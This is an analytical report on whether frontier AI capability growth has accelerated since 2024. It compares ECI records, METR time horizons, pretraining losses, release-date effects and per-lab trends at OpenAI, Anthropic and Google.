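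Their date of December 2025 may mark a second acceleration, or an acceleration only in research skills. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which does not depend on any set of tasks, also began to fall faster in early 2026. The ECI shows no clear second change at that time.

### Has growth already begun to slow?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An S-curve rises faster and faster until an inflection point, then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. Their inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already started to slow.

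They also propose a reason. In their model, a time horizon is the product of two abilities, each following its own S-curve:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The first ability comes mainly from the size of a model and its training data, and the second from training it to reason. They estimate that the first reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would reach its own in June 2026. They prove, for a simplified version, that a product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing in a way that looks exponential until the last one levels off. After that, exponential growth would continue only if new breakthroughs kept arriving, and we cannot tell from past data whether they will.

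The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The method of comparison favors the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimizing errors in minutes, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and they then compared both curves by their errors in minutes. The mean squared error in minutes depends mostly on the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes by 10% adds nine times as much to the squared error as predicting double GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes (own calculation). The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter.

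The result also depends on where the sample ends. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the sample, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks. If that model is added, the best-fitting S-curve has its inflection point after the end of the data, so the fit no longer indicates a slowdown (own calculation from METR's estimates). The interval around the Claude Opus 4.5 estimate includes the supposed ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview later reached the 16-hour range on METR's revised tasks, nearly five times that ceiling.

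METR gives a more general reason to distrust fitted S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The model with two abilities is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. Ge and colleagues describe it as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their fits do not justify that title, but they are right to warn that a good fit to past data does not guarantee future growth.

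### Four curves with the same past

A 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Its Bayesian model estimates each task's difficulty, each AI model's ability and the trend in ability together, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

The analyst tried four shapes for the trend in ability. A straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic accelerates, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted METR's revised data about equally well, but they gave very different average dates for when the 50% time horizon would pass two milestones.

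| Trend in ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating curve | Almost never | Almost never |

This is not evidence against the acceleration of 2024. The main analysis uses only the models that METR re-estimated with its new tasks, and according to the analyst, that series begins roughly at the well-known bend in the trend. The sample can therefore be used to test whether growth has continued to accelerate since the bend, but not whether it was slower before, and the test does not favor any of the four curves.

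When the analyst added METR's older models, all four smooth curves fit the bend poorly. The analyst did not fit a line with a breakpoint, partly because the computation takes so long. In reply, a METR researcher guessed that a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration would fit the whole period since 2019 best. A forecaster therefore needs the results from both samples, because they are relevant to different questions.

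### Could both measures share the same flaw?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both show faster progress from 2024, which seems to strengthen the finding, but some critics object that the agreement may come from a shared flaw. Both measures combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones. If the newer tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress could appear to speed up when models move from the old tests to the new.

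The older part of METR's benchmark consists of tasks that take people a few seconds, and the newer part consists of longer software projects. Many of the ECI's benchmarks published from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models improved most. According to the critics, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. WeirdML is a single benchmark that doesn't combine older and newer parts in this way, and it showed no acceleration.

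Epoch AI's formula already estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so a steep benchmark does not by itself make models look more capable. But this correction works only if all benchmarks follow the same kind of S-shaped curve, and the critics doubt that they do.

In a rough worst case, the formula corrects none of the difference, so the later rate is too high by a factor of 1.5 and the true rate is 9.5 points a year instead of 14.2 (own calculation). That is still well above the rate of 2.3 points a year for the overall records before September 2024, but only about 1.5 times the non-reasoning rate of 6.4.

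A related problem in METR's data probably has the opposite effect, hiding part of the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so horizons should rise unusually fast while models pass through that range. The leading models did so between 2023 and late 2024. Epoch AI's breakpoint for the time horizon is in October 2024, when the best horizon was already about 30 minutes, so this distortion would exaggerate growth before the breakpoint. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

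One way to test the objection on the ECI is to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it came out. Nobody could have designed those benchmarks around the model's strengths, though its developers could still have trained for them. Even a proponent of the objection expects the speed-up to shrink only slightly.

On the present evidence, the best models have improved faster since mid-2024 than they did between GPT-4 and mid-2024. This holds for every version of the ECI records above, although the margin is small if GPT-4 is left out. The claims that progress doubled in speed, that its rate changed in April 2024, or that it is still accelerating are supported only with particular samples or curves.

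## Does it matter whether models are dated by release or by training?

Epoch AI dates the models in its table by their public release. Developers finish training a model weeks or months earlier, and their own staff often use it in the meantime. Dating models by the end of training would give the same growth rate if this gap were the same for every model, but a different rate if the gap shrank or grew over the years or varied from model to model.

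### The dates a model can carry

Developers pretrain a model and then train it further, largely with reinforcement learning. After that, they use it internally, test it and release it publicly, although these stages can overlap.

| Date | Question it suits | Is it usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | How fast is pretraining improving? | Rarely |
| End of all training | How fast is the technology improving? | Rarely |
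| First internal use | How capable are the models that labs use in their own research? | Rarely |
| Evaluation | When did evaluators know what the model could do? | Often only the date of the report |
| Public release | What can customers use? | Yes |

The end of pretraining is the natural date for log-perplexity, which describes the base model before later training, but a poor date for capability scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model, dating them by the end of pretraining would assign the same date to two scores 22 points apart.

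The date of first internal use matters most for studying how AI speeds up AI research, because a lab's researchers benefit from a model as soon as they can use it. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold. An analyst who studied this effect with release dates would date its cause too late.

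Evaluation dates are easier to find but less consistent. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists when METR published its findings on each model, but the gap between a model's release and its report varies.

| Model | Public release | METR's report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 45 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
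| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |

METR must have tested o3 and GPT-5 before their release, since an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The date of a report therefore also differs from the date of the evaluation. In the earlier example with four time horizons from 2025, changing only the date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from its release to METR's report, shortens the doubling time from 120 to 113 days (own calculation).

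A model's training can't have ended before its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information in its training data. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gives a cutoff of April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but training may have continued for months after that. The cutoff also doesn't show when pretraining ended, because developers can add recent documents afterwards.

### How a changing lag tilts the line

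The release lag is the time between the end of a model's training and its public release. Suppose that scores rise steadily with the date t on which training ends:

score = a + b · t

If every model has the same lag L, its release date is r = t + L. Replacing t with r − L gives

score = (a − b · L) + b · r

The slope is still b, but the whole line moves right by L. This shift matters when estimating how capable a lab's unreleased models are. If capability grows by 14.2 points a year, as on Epoch AI's reasoning line, a developer with a three-month lag has unreleased models about 3.6 points better than its released ones. With a seven-month lag, the difference is 8.3 points (own calculations).

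Now suppose that the lag changes by λ for each unit of training time, so that L = L₀ + λ · t. The release date becomes r = L₀ + (1 + λ) · t, and

slope by release date = b / (1 + λ)

If the lag falls from seven months to three over three years of training, λ is −4/36, or −0.11. The slope by release date is then 1/0.89 times the slope by training date, or about 12% steeper, because models trained over 36 months are released over 32. A doubling time of 120 days by training date would appear as 107 days by release date. If the lag instead grew from three months to seven over the same period, perhaps because safety tests took longer, the release-date slope would underestimate the technology's pace by 10% (own calculations).

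A sudden cut in the lag produces a jump in scores instead. If developers had shortened their lag by four months when reasoning models appeared, scores would have jumped by four months' worth of progress. Epoch AI's non-reasoning line rises 6.4 points a year, so the jump would have been 2.1 points, less than half of the 4.7-point gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning lines in September 2024 (own calculation).

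Shorter lags between training and release can't explain a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's reasoning line covers 21 months of releases, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. For shorter lags alone to double its slope, those 21 months would have to contain the results of 42 months of training, so the lag would have to fall by 21 months. Even GPT-4's unusually long lag was much shorter than that.

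### GPT-4 and the slow year after it

OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4's date affects the fitted growth rate more than most models' dates do because GPT-4 has high leverage in the series of ECI records.

When models are dated by release, the 18 overall records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 rise by 13.6 points a year. Dating GPT-4 by training instead, seven months earlier, and leaving the other dates unchanged lowers this to 12.0. But the other models also had a lag between training and release. If that lag was three months for each of them, the slope is 12.7 points a year, because only the four-month difference from GPT-4's lag affects it (own calculations).

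Dating models by training also lengthens the slow period after GPT-4. By release date, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The longest lead since then, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, Epoch AI reports. If Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead, had a three-month lag between training and release, the interval between the two models grows from under 12 months to nearly 16 by training date. This makes the slow period look even slower and the later speed-up larger, so GPT-4's late release did not create the slow year.

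### Irregular lags make the line flatter

The lag between training and release can also vary without any trend. A model released unusually long after training has a low score for its release date, while one released quickly has a high score for its date. Both make the fitted line flatter than one based on training dates.

If the lags are unrelated to the training dates and to the models' other differences, then for a large sample

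slope by release date = b · V / (V + s²)

Here V is the variance of the training dates and s is the standard deviation of the lags. When training dates are spread evenly over T months, V is T²/12. The table shows how much irregular lags flatten the slope (own calculations).

| Period covered | Lags vary by 1 month | By 2 months | By 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 25% | 43% |
| 2 years | 2% | 8% | 16% |
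| 3 years | 1% | 4% | 8% |

Irregular lags between training and release barely affect the growth rate fitted to a long series but can badly distort one fitted to a short series. They also offset part of the steepening caused by a shrinking lag. If lags fall from seven months to three over three years, the slope by release date is about 12% too steep, but only about 7% if lags also vary by two months around that trend (own calculation).

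The size of the effect also depends on the rule for choosing frontier models. A model released long after training may no longer be the best when it comes out, and a rule that includes only record-holders would then exclude it. So the lag between training and release probably varies less among record-holders than among all models.

A release-date trend is still valid for a customer who wants to know what will be on sale next year, because the irregular timing of releases is part of what they need to predict. The flattening is an error only if the analyst presents the slope as the pace of progress in the underlying technology.

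### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's perplexity figures show how the choice of date can matter for a single lab. The 13 figures go back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra and Denain plotted them by release date for METR and fitted a line that could bend once. The line bends in February 2026, when the rate rises from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, a 7.1-fold increase.

The chart also includes an unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain leave out of the fit. A model without a release date must be plotted at some other date, and Raschka describes the horizontal axis of OpenAI's own chart as showing the "release or evaluation date". Leaving the model out avoids mixing release dates with evaluation dates in the fit. Suppose the model would have been exactly on the recent trend if OpenAI had released it three months after the date on the chart. Plotted at the earlier date, it would be 0.039 below the line,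 or almost two years of progress at the old rate (own calculation).

A shorter release lag explains very little of the bend. Between February and November 2026 the fitted line fell by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate (own calculation). To account for the whole drop, the lag would have had to shrink by more than four years over those nine months, which is not plausible.

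The exact ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the existence of a change. METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is this sensitive because the earlier rate is close to zero. With the later rate fixed at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 gives ten (own calculation).

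The earlier rate also averages over uneven progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better on this measure. The larger GPT-4.5 did about as well as the much newer GPT-5.5. Models began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3.

Part of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o another, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for the switch. If the newer tokens contain more text on average, each one is harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the earlier slope too flat and the speed-up too large. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the test text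 is small.

Techkoll reports that METR researchers found no matching bend in capability scores, whether measured by the ECI or by METR's own capability index. In a note of 5 December 2026, the researchers suggested that benchmarks also reward a model's skill at using extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning, so scores can rise even when the base model has barely improved. OpenAI's progress may have come more from this skill in some years and more from better base models in others. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that such notes get less review than its reports. Release lags can't explain the mismatch, because a model has the same release date whether the analyst plots its loss or its capability score.

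### Did a backlog reach release at once?

Another explanation is the delay between a discovery and the first model that uses it, which can be much longer than the release lag. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Those improvements then reached the public together in a model called Spud, around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

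The rapid progress after Spud fits this account too. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, gw suggests, it could use computing power that earlier runs had left idle and scale up several times in quick succession. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. That left time for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest ones take three or four months.

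gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the default explanation that others have to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. The criticism has force because a backlog would change what the steep line predicts. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the two fitted lines together fall by about 0.19 over four years, or 0.047 a year (own calculation). If OpenAI's research advanced steadily all that time and only its arrival in models was uneven, 0.047 is closer to the true pace than either 0.022 or 0.156. The loss should then fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

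The unreleased model is some evidence that this has not happened yet, since Mowshowitz notes another gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra. But gw's account would also predict one more large improvement if OpenAI were still catching up on scale. The models released in 2027 will be a better test.

More data about the existing models would help sooner. Cotra and Denain discuss what else would be useful, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of date. If loss plotted against compute stays on the earlier line, larger training runs explain the bend. If recent models do better than older ones would have done with the same compute, OpenAI's methods have improved. The end date of each pretraining run would also show how many separate runs the 13 models represent. This matters because several models built on one pretrained base would make progress look flat until the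 next base arrived.

Kaplan's loss curve for Anthropic, published on 4 December 2026, allows a comparison with a second lab. METR sees a similar but less distinct change in that curve.

### Adding unreleased models to Anthropic's index

METR had access to unreleased models when it studied Anthropic's progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report is based on about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and on interviews with staff. Its main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

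METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, says it compared the last 12 months with the 12 before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the finding applies to well-specified tasks and that METR attributes much of the speed-up to AI itself.

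Outsiders can check only a small part of this case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can redraw the AECI chart, but METR's confidence rests partly on data they can't see.

Including unreleased models changes the shape of the trend more than the estimated speed-up. Anthropic's unreleased models continue to improve quickly after the jump in scores that came with its large Mythos models, which makes it hard to defend the view that the jump was a one-time gain. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, an analyst could argue that scores jumped once and otherwise rose at their old pace. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9-fold, a small change compared with an interval from 1.3 to 3.

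Adding unreleased models can also distort the fitted growth rate if they are dated differently from the released ones. Suppose a lab finishes one model a month, its scores rise by 15 points a year, and it releases each model three months after training. An analyst plots nine released models by release date and adds three unreleased ones at the date their training ended. The fitted slope is 18.7 points a year, about 25% too steep, although the true rate stayed constant (own calculation). This happens because the last three models to be trained are plotted without the three-month lag that applies to the other nine.

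An analyst can avoid this by dating every model by the same event, either the end of training or first internal use. If those dates are secret, the next best choice is to leave unreleased models out of the main fit and show them separately, as Cotra and Denain did with OpenAI's.

### One chart, redrawn several ways

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's AECI chart with different models and trend lines. The charts are informal. They rely on the points that METR published and have no margins of error, but they show how much the apparent break depends on the selection.

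Some versions show only public models or only Opus models, Anthropic's largest family before Mythos. Another leaves out the smaller Sonnet models, which tend to trail the Opus models of their time. dprkay found it hard not to see a jump at Mythos, because the first Mythos model was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. METR had rejected a jump without a change in slope. dprkay accepts this and finds that a jump and a steeper slope together fit the data well, though the slope increases by less than METR estimated.

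| Models and trend line | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Public and unreleased models (METR) | About 1.9 |
| Estimate before METR added the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| Jump at Mythos and a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 |

The ten-week delay in the last row reflects another kind of lag. If Mythos sped up Anthropic's research, new models could not have benefited at once, because researchers first had to learn to use it well and Anthropic then had to train a model with the methods they found. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to later training. If a trend line gets steeper on the day Mythos arrived, an earlier cause, such as the arrival of Claude Opus 4.5, would therefore explain it better.

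Without the Mythos models, the recent rate for the remaining models, mostly Opus, is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates can't both continue for long, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models are catching up, partly by learning from the outputs of Mythos. Forecasting Anthropic's progress from Opus models alone would extend a temporary catch-up into the future.

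Two of the unreleased models have the same dates on the chart as public models, and their scores differ from those models' by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one pretrained model. If so, the two scores are hardly independent evidence, and a fit that counts both gives that pretraining run double weight. An advantage of the shared date is that the unreleased version does not appear to have a shorter lag than the public one.

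dprkay's own view is that Anthropic is now improving about twice as fast as before, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026. The published points can't settle this. Their error bars are wide enough, dprkay concedes, that the true scores might follow a single straight line.

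## How does the choice of labs change the trend?

A trend fitted to the best model from any lab can get steeper even though no lab has sped up. For example, if lab A starts at 126 points and gains 6 a year, while lab B starts at 120 and gains 12, lab B catches up after one year, and the best score then rises by 12 points a year instead of 6 (own calculation).

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Best score | Gain in best score | Average of the two labs |
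|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 120 | 126 | | 123 |
| 1 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 6 | 132 |
| 2 | 138 | 144 | 144 | 12 | 141 |
| 3 | 144 | 156 | 156 | 12 | 150 |

The joint frontier, which is the best score from any lab, rises at the pace of whichever lab leads. If every lab improves at a steady pace, a lab that starts behind can take the lead only by improving faster than the leader, so each change of leader makes the frontier steeper. Once the fastest lab leads, the frontier rises at a constant rate.

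The faster pace is real for a customer who always buys the best model. But AI research did not become twice as productive after year 1 and will not keep speeding up, although an analyst who saw only the best scores might conclude otherwise. The analyst can check this by fitting a separate line to each lab frontier, which is the running maximum of one developer's scores. Averaging the frontiers of a fixed group of labs also works, because the average is straight when each lab's line is straight.

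### The argument that each lab sped up once

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the rough doubling of the industry's pace on the ECI in 2024 to OpenAI (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, LessWrong, November 2026). OpenAI's models improved faster, overtook the others and then led for so long that the frontier trend and the OpenAI trend became almost the same.

Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, according to nostalgebraist. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025 instead, which is visible in the public scores alone. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab sped up, so it was slightly faster again once both had, which let it catch up and take the lead.

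Each lab's own trend line bends, so the speed-up does not come only from switching between two straight lines when the leader changes. But because the leader changed, someone who hears that the pace of progress doubled in 2024 and again in 2025 may conclude that it is now four times as fast, although each lab's pace only doubled once. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic sped up for the same reason OpenAI had earlier, which was large-scale reinforcement learning that trains models to reason. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of that time were too weak to help much.

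### Each lab's own records

Epoch AI's September 2026 table can be used to test this argument. The slopes below are this report's own calculations from each lab's own record-holding models. The margins are ordinary 95% margins for a straight-line fit.

| Lab and period | Models | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 to August 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), GPT-4o (May and August 2024) | 2.0 ± 2.1 |
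| Anthropic, July 2023 to October 2024 | Claude 2, Claude Instant, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June and October 2024) | 11.1 ± 1.2 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 to April 2026 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.4 ± 3.3 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 to June 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | 15.5 ± 3.5 |

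OpenAI's pace rose about sevenfold and Anthropic's only 1.4-fold, which supports the claim that the change in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. But OpenAI's early slope comes from only four models, and the margins are calculated as if every score were exact. The 90% interval for GPT-4 is 9.3 points wide, while OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.9 points over the early period. If Epoch AI had no score for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the series would start with the June version and the early slope would be 6.6 points a year. OpenAI's speed-up would then be 2.2-fold, close to the doubling that nostalgebraist describes.

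The two early lines cross in mid-April 2024, the month when Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the industry-wide change. If neither lab had changed its pace, growth at the joint frontier would still have risen from 2 to 11 points a year at that date, because Anthropic took the lead. But the change of leader cannot explain the whole speed-up. At its early pace, Anthropic would have reached 152 points by June 2026, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (own calculations).

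Removing a lab from the joint frontier is another way to measure its influence. The table compares the records set before and after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 (own calculations).

| Labs included | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6-fold |
| All except Anthropic | 2.0 | 14.0 | 7-fold |
| All except OpenAI, starting with Claude 2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 1.5-fold |

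Excluding OpenAI's models removes most of the acceleration. If the remaining series starts with Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 instead of Claude 2 in July, the earlier rate is 13.5 points a year and the speed-up is only 1.1-fold. The later rate is nearly the same in every row, so the choice between these groups of labs matters little for estimating the recent pace but a great deal for estimating how much progress has sped up.

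Google's own record scores show no speed-up. They rose by 13.9 points a year from PaLM 2 in May 2023 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, and by 12.2 points a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Each slope comes from only four models (own calculations).

### How the window changes the comparison

The early and late periods for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the months when each lab moved to reasoning models. OpenAI's best score rose by 13.6 points between August and December 2024, more than four times as much as in the previous 17 months. Anthropic's rose by 7.5 points between October 2024 and February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. That model scored 4 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, but Anthropic then gained only 8 points a year until September 2025, no faster than before (own calculations).

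Splitting the series at autumn 2025 gives a better test of Anthropic's supposed later change. Anthropic's nine records from Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise by 12.5 points a year, and its six from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 rise by 18.9. The later rate is 1.5 times the earlier one, or 1.3 times without Claude Fable 5 (own calculations).

But OpenAI's records sped up in much the same way, rising by 12.6 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and by 19.9 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro. This is some evidence against the argument that each lab sped up only once. The table also shows no sign that Anthropic was improving faster than OpenAI by mid-2026.

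The evidence for a bend in autumn 2025 is still stronger for Anthropic. Fitting two separate lines instead of one reduces the total squared error for Anthropic's 14 records from 39.9 to 21.2. For OpenAI's 10 records since o1-mini, the error falls only from 13.1 to 9.6, so a single line describes them almost as well (own calculations). Even Anthropic's improvement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the date of the split was chosen after looking at the data.

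The exact slopes will also change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the index that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models, which would help with records this close together.

### Late reasoning training or help from AI?

The rival explanation for Anthropic's later speed-up is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. Cotra reads METR's assessment of Anthropic this way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

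These two explanations are partly compatible. Reasoning training could have started Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, and AI assistance could have sustained it in 2026. They differ on whether the current pace depends on reasoning training or on AI assistance.

Cotra estimates how much help from AI the rival explanation requires. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Discovering better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

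rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, discovering methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so Cotra estimates that the help needed today is very roughly tenfold, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate depends on the model and would be higher if labor mattered less than experiments.

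Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI helps test whether AI assistance explains Anthropic's pace, because OpenAI's researchers also have strong AI tools. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if it does, OpenAI should have sped up noticeably too. According to OpenAI's own data, its researchers' use of coding tools grew about tenfold from July to November 2026 and each contributor changed far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion.

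The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of computing power could limit the number of experiments even while AI helped researchers choose better ones. Growth in OpenAI's ECI records also sped up after October 2025, by about as much as Anthropic's. If that speedup is real, it is more consistent with a cause common to both labs than with one specific to Anthropic. But the speedup began before the growth in tool use that Grendel1209 describes.

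METR's estimate also depends on which labs it includes. Lorica reports a speed-up of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold for Anthropic, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4-fold when models from other labs are included. The joint frontier in Epoch AI's table gives the same ratio. It rises 12.7 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro and 18.3 from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, although the two slopes' margins of error overlap (own calculation). A smaller speed-up across labs follows from nostalgebraist's argument, because OpenAI was already moving fast in the earlier period. It would also occur if Anthropic benefited more from its AI tools than other labs did.

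In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Todd also suggests that one strong recent result may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which could not continue. Labs could likewise expand reasoning training quickly because they began with small budgets, but its growth must slow once it uses a large share of their computing power.

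The next year of data should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic's speed-up came from reasoning training, its trend should stay straight at the new rate or flatten. If better AI keeps making research faster, the trend should keep steepening, and so should the trends at other labs with comparable tools. A lab that adopted reasoning training late but used strong coding agents early would be especially informative, because the two explanations imply different dates for its speed-up. It would also help if Anthropic published when it expanded its reinforcement learning, and by how much.

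Existing data on pretraining loss provide a further test. Researchers measure this loss on the base model before reinforcement learning, so reasoning training cannot directly make it fall faster, but AI assistance could, by helping researchers improve pretraining.

### Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses next to OpenAI's in December 2026. Anthropic's series runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

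The values on the two curves are not comparable. Each lab tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict because it is more repetitive. The labs also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a file, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. If one lab splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first reports a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00 (own calculation).

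oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even slopes need care. If both models in the example improved by a tenth, the first lab's loss would fall by 0.08 and the second lab's by 0.10. A safer comparison is the ratio between the later and earlier slopes of each curve, because a constant difference in token length cancels out.

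Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026, and METR sees a similar but less distinct change at Anthropic. OpenAI's change may reflect the backlog of pretraining research that gw describes. Late reasoning training alone would not easily explain changes at both labs in the same year, but Anthropic's is too unclear to show that both changed at the same time for the same reason.

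Earlier Claude models show the same mismatch between loss and capability as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, according to oaoage. Anthropic was therefore already making large gains from later stages of training by February 2025. nostalgebraist's argument is consistent with this if Anthropic scaled up that training afterwards, but the early gains make "late" harder to define.

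OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, better than o3's 0.902, but scored 137 on the same index while o3 scored 149. The same lab's models can therefore rank in opposite orders on loss and on capability.

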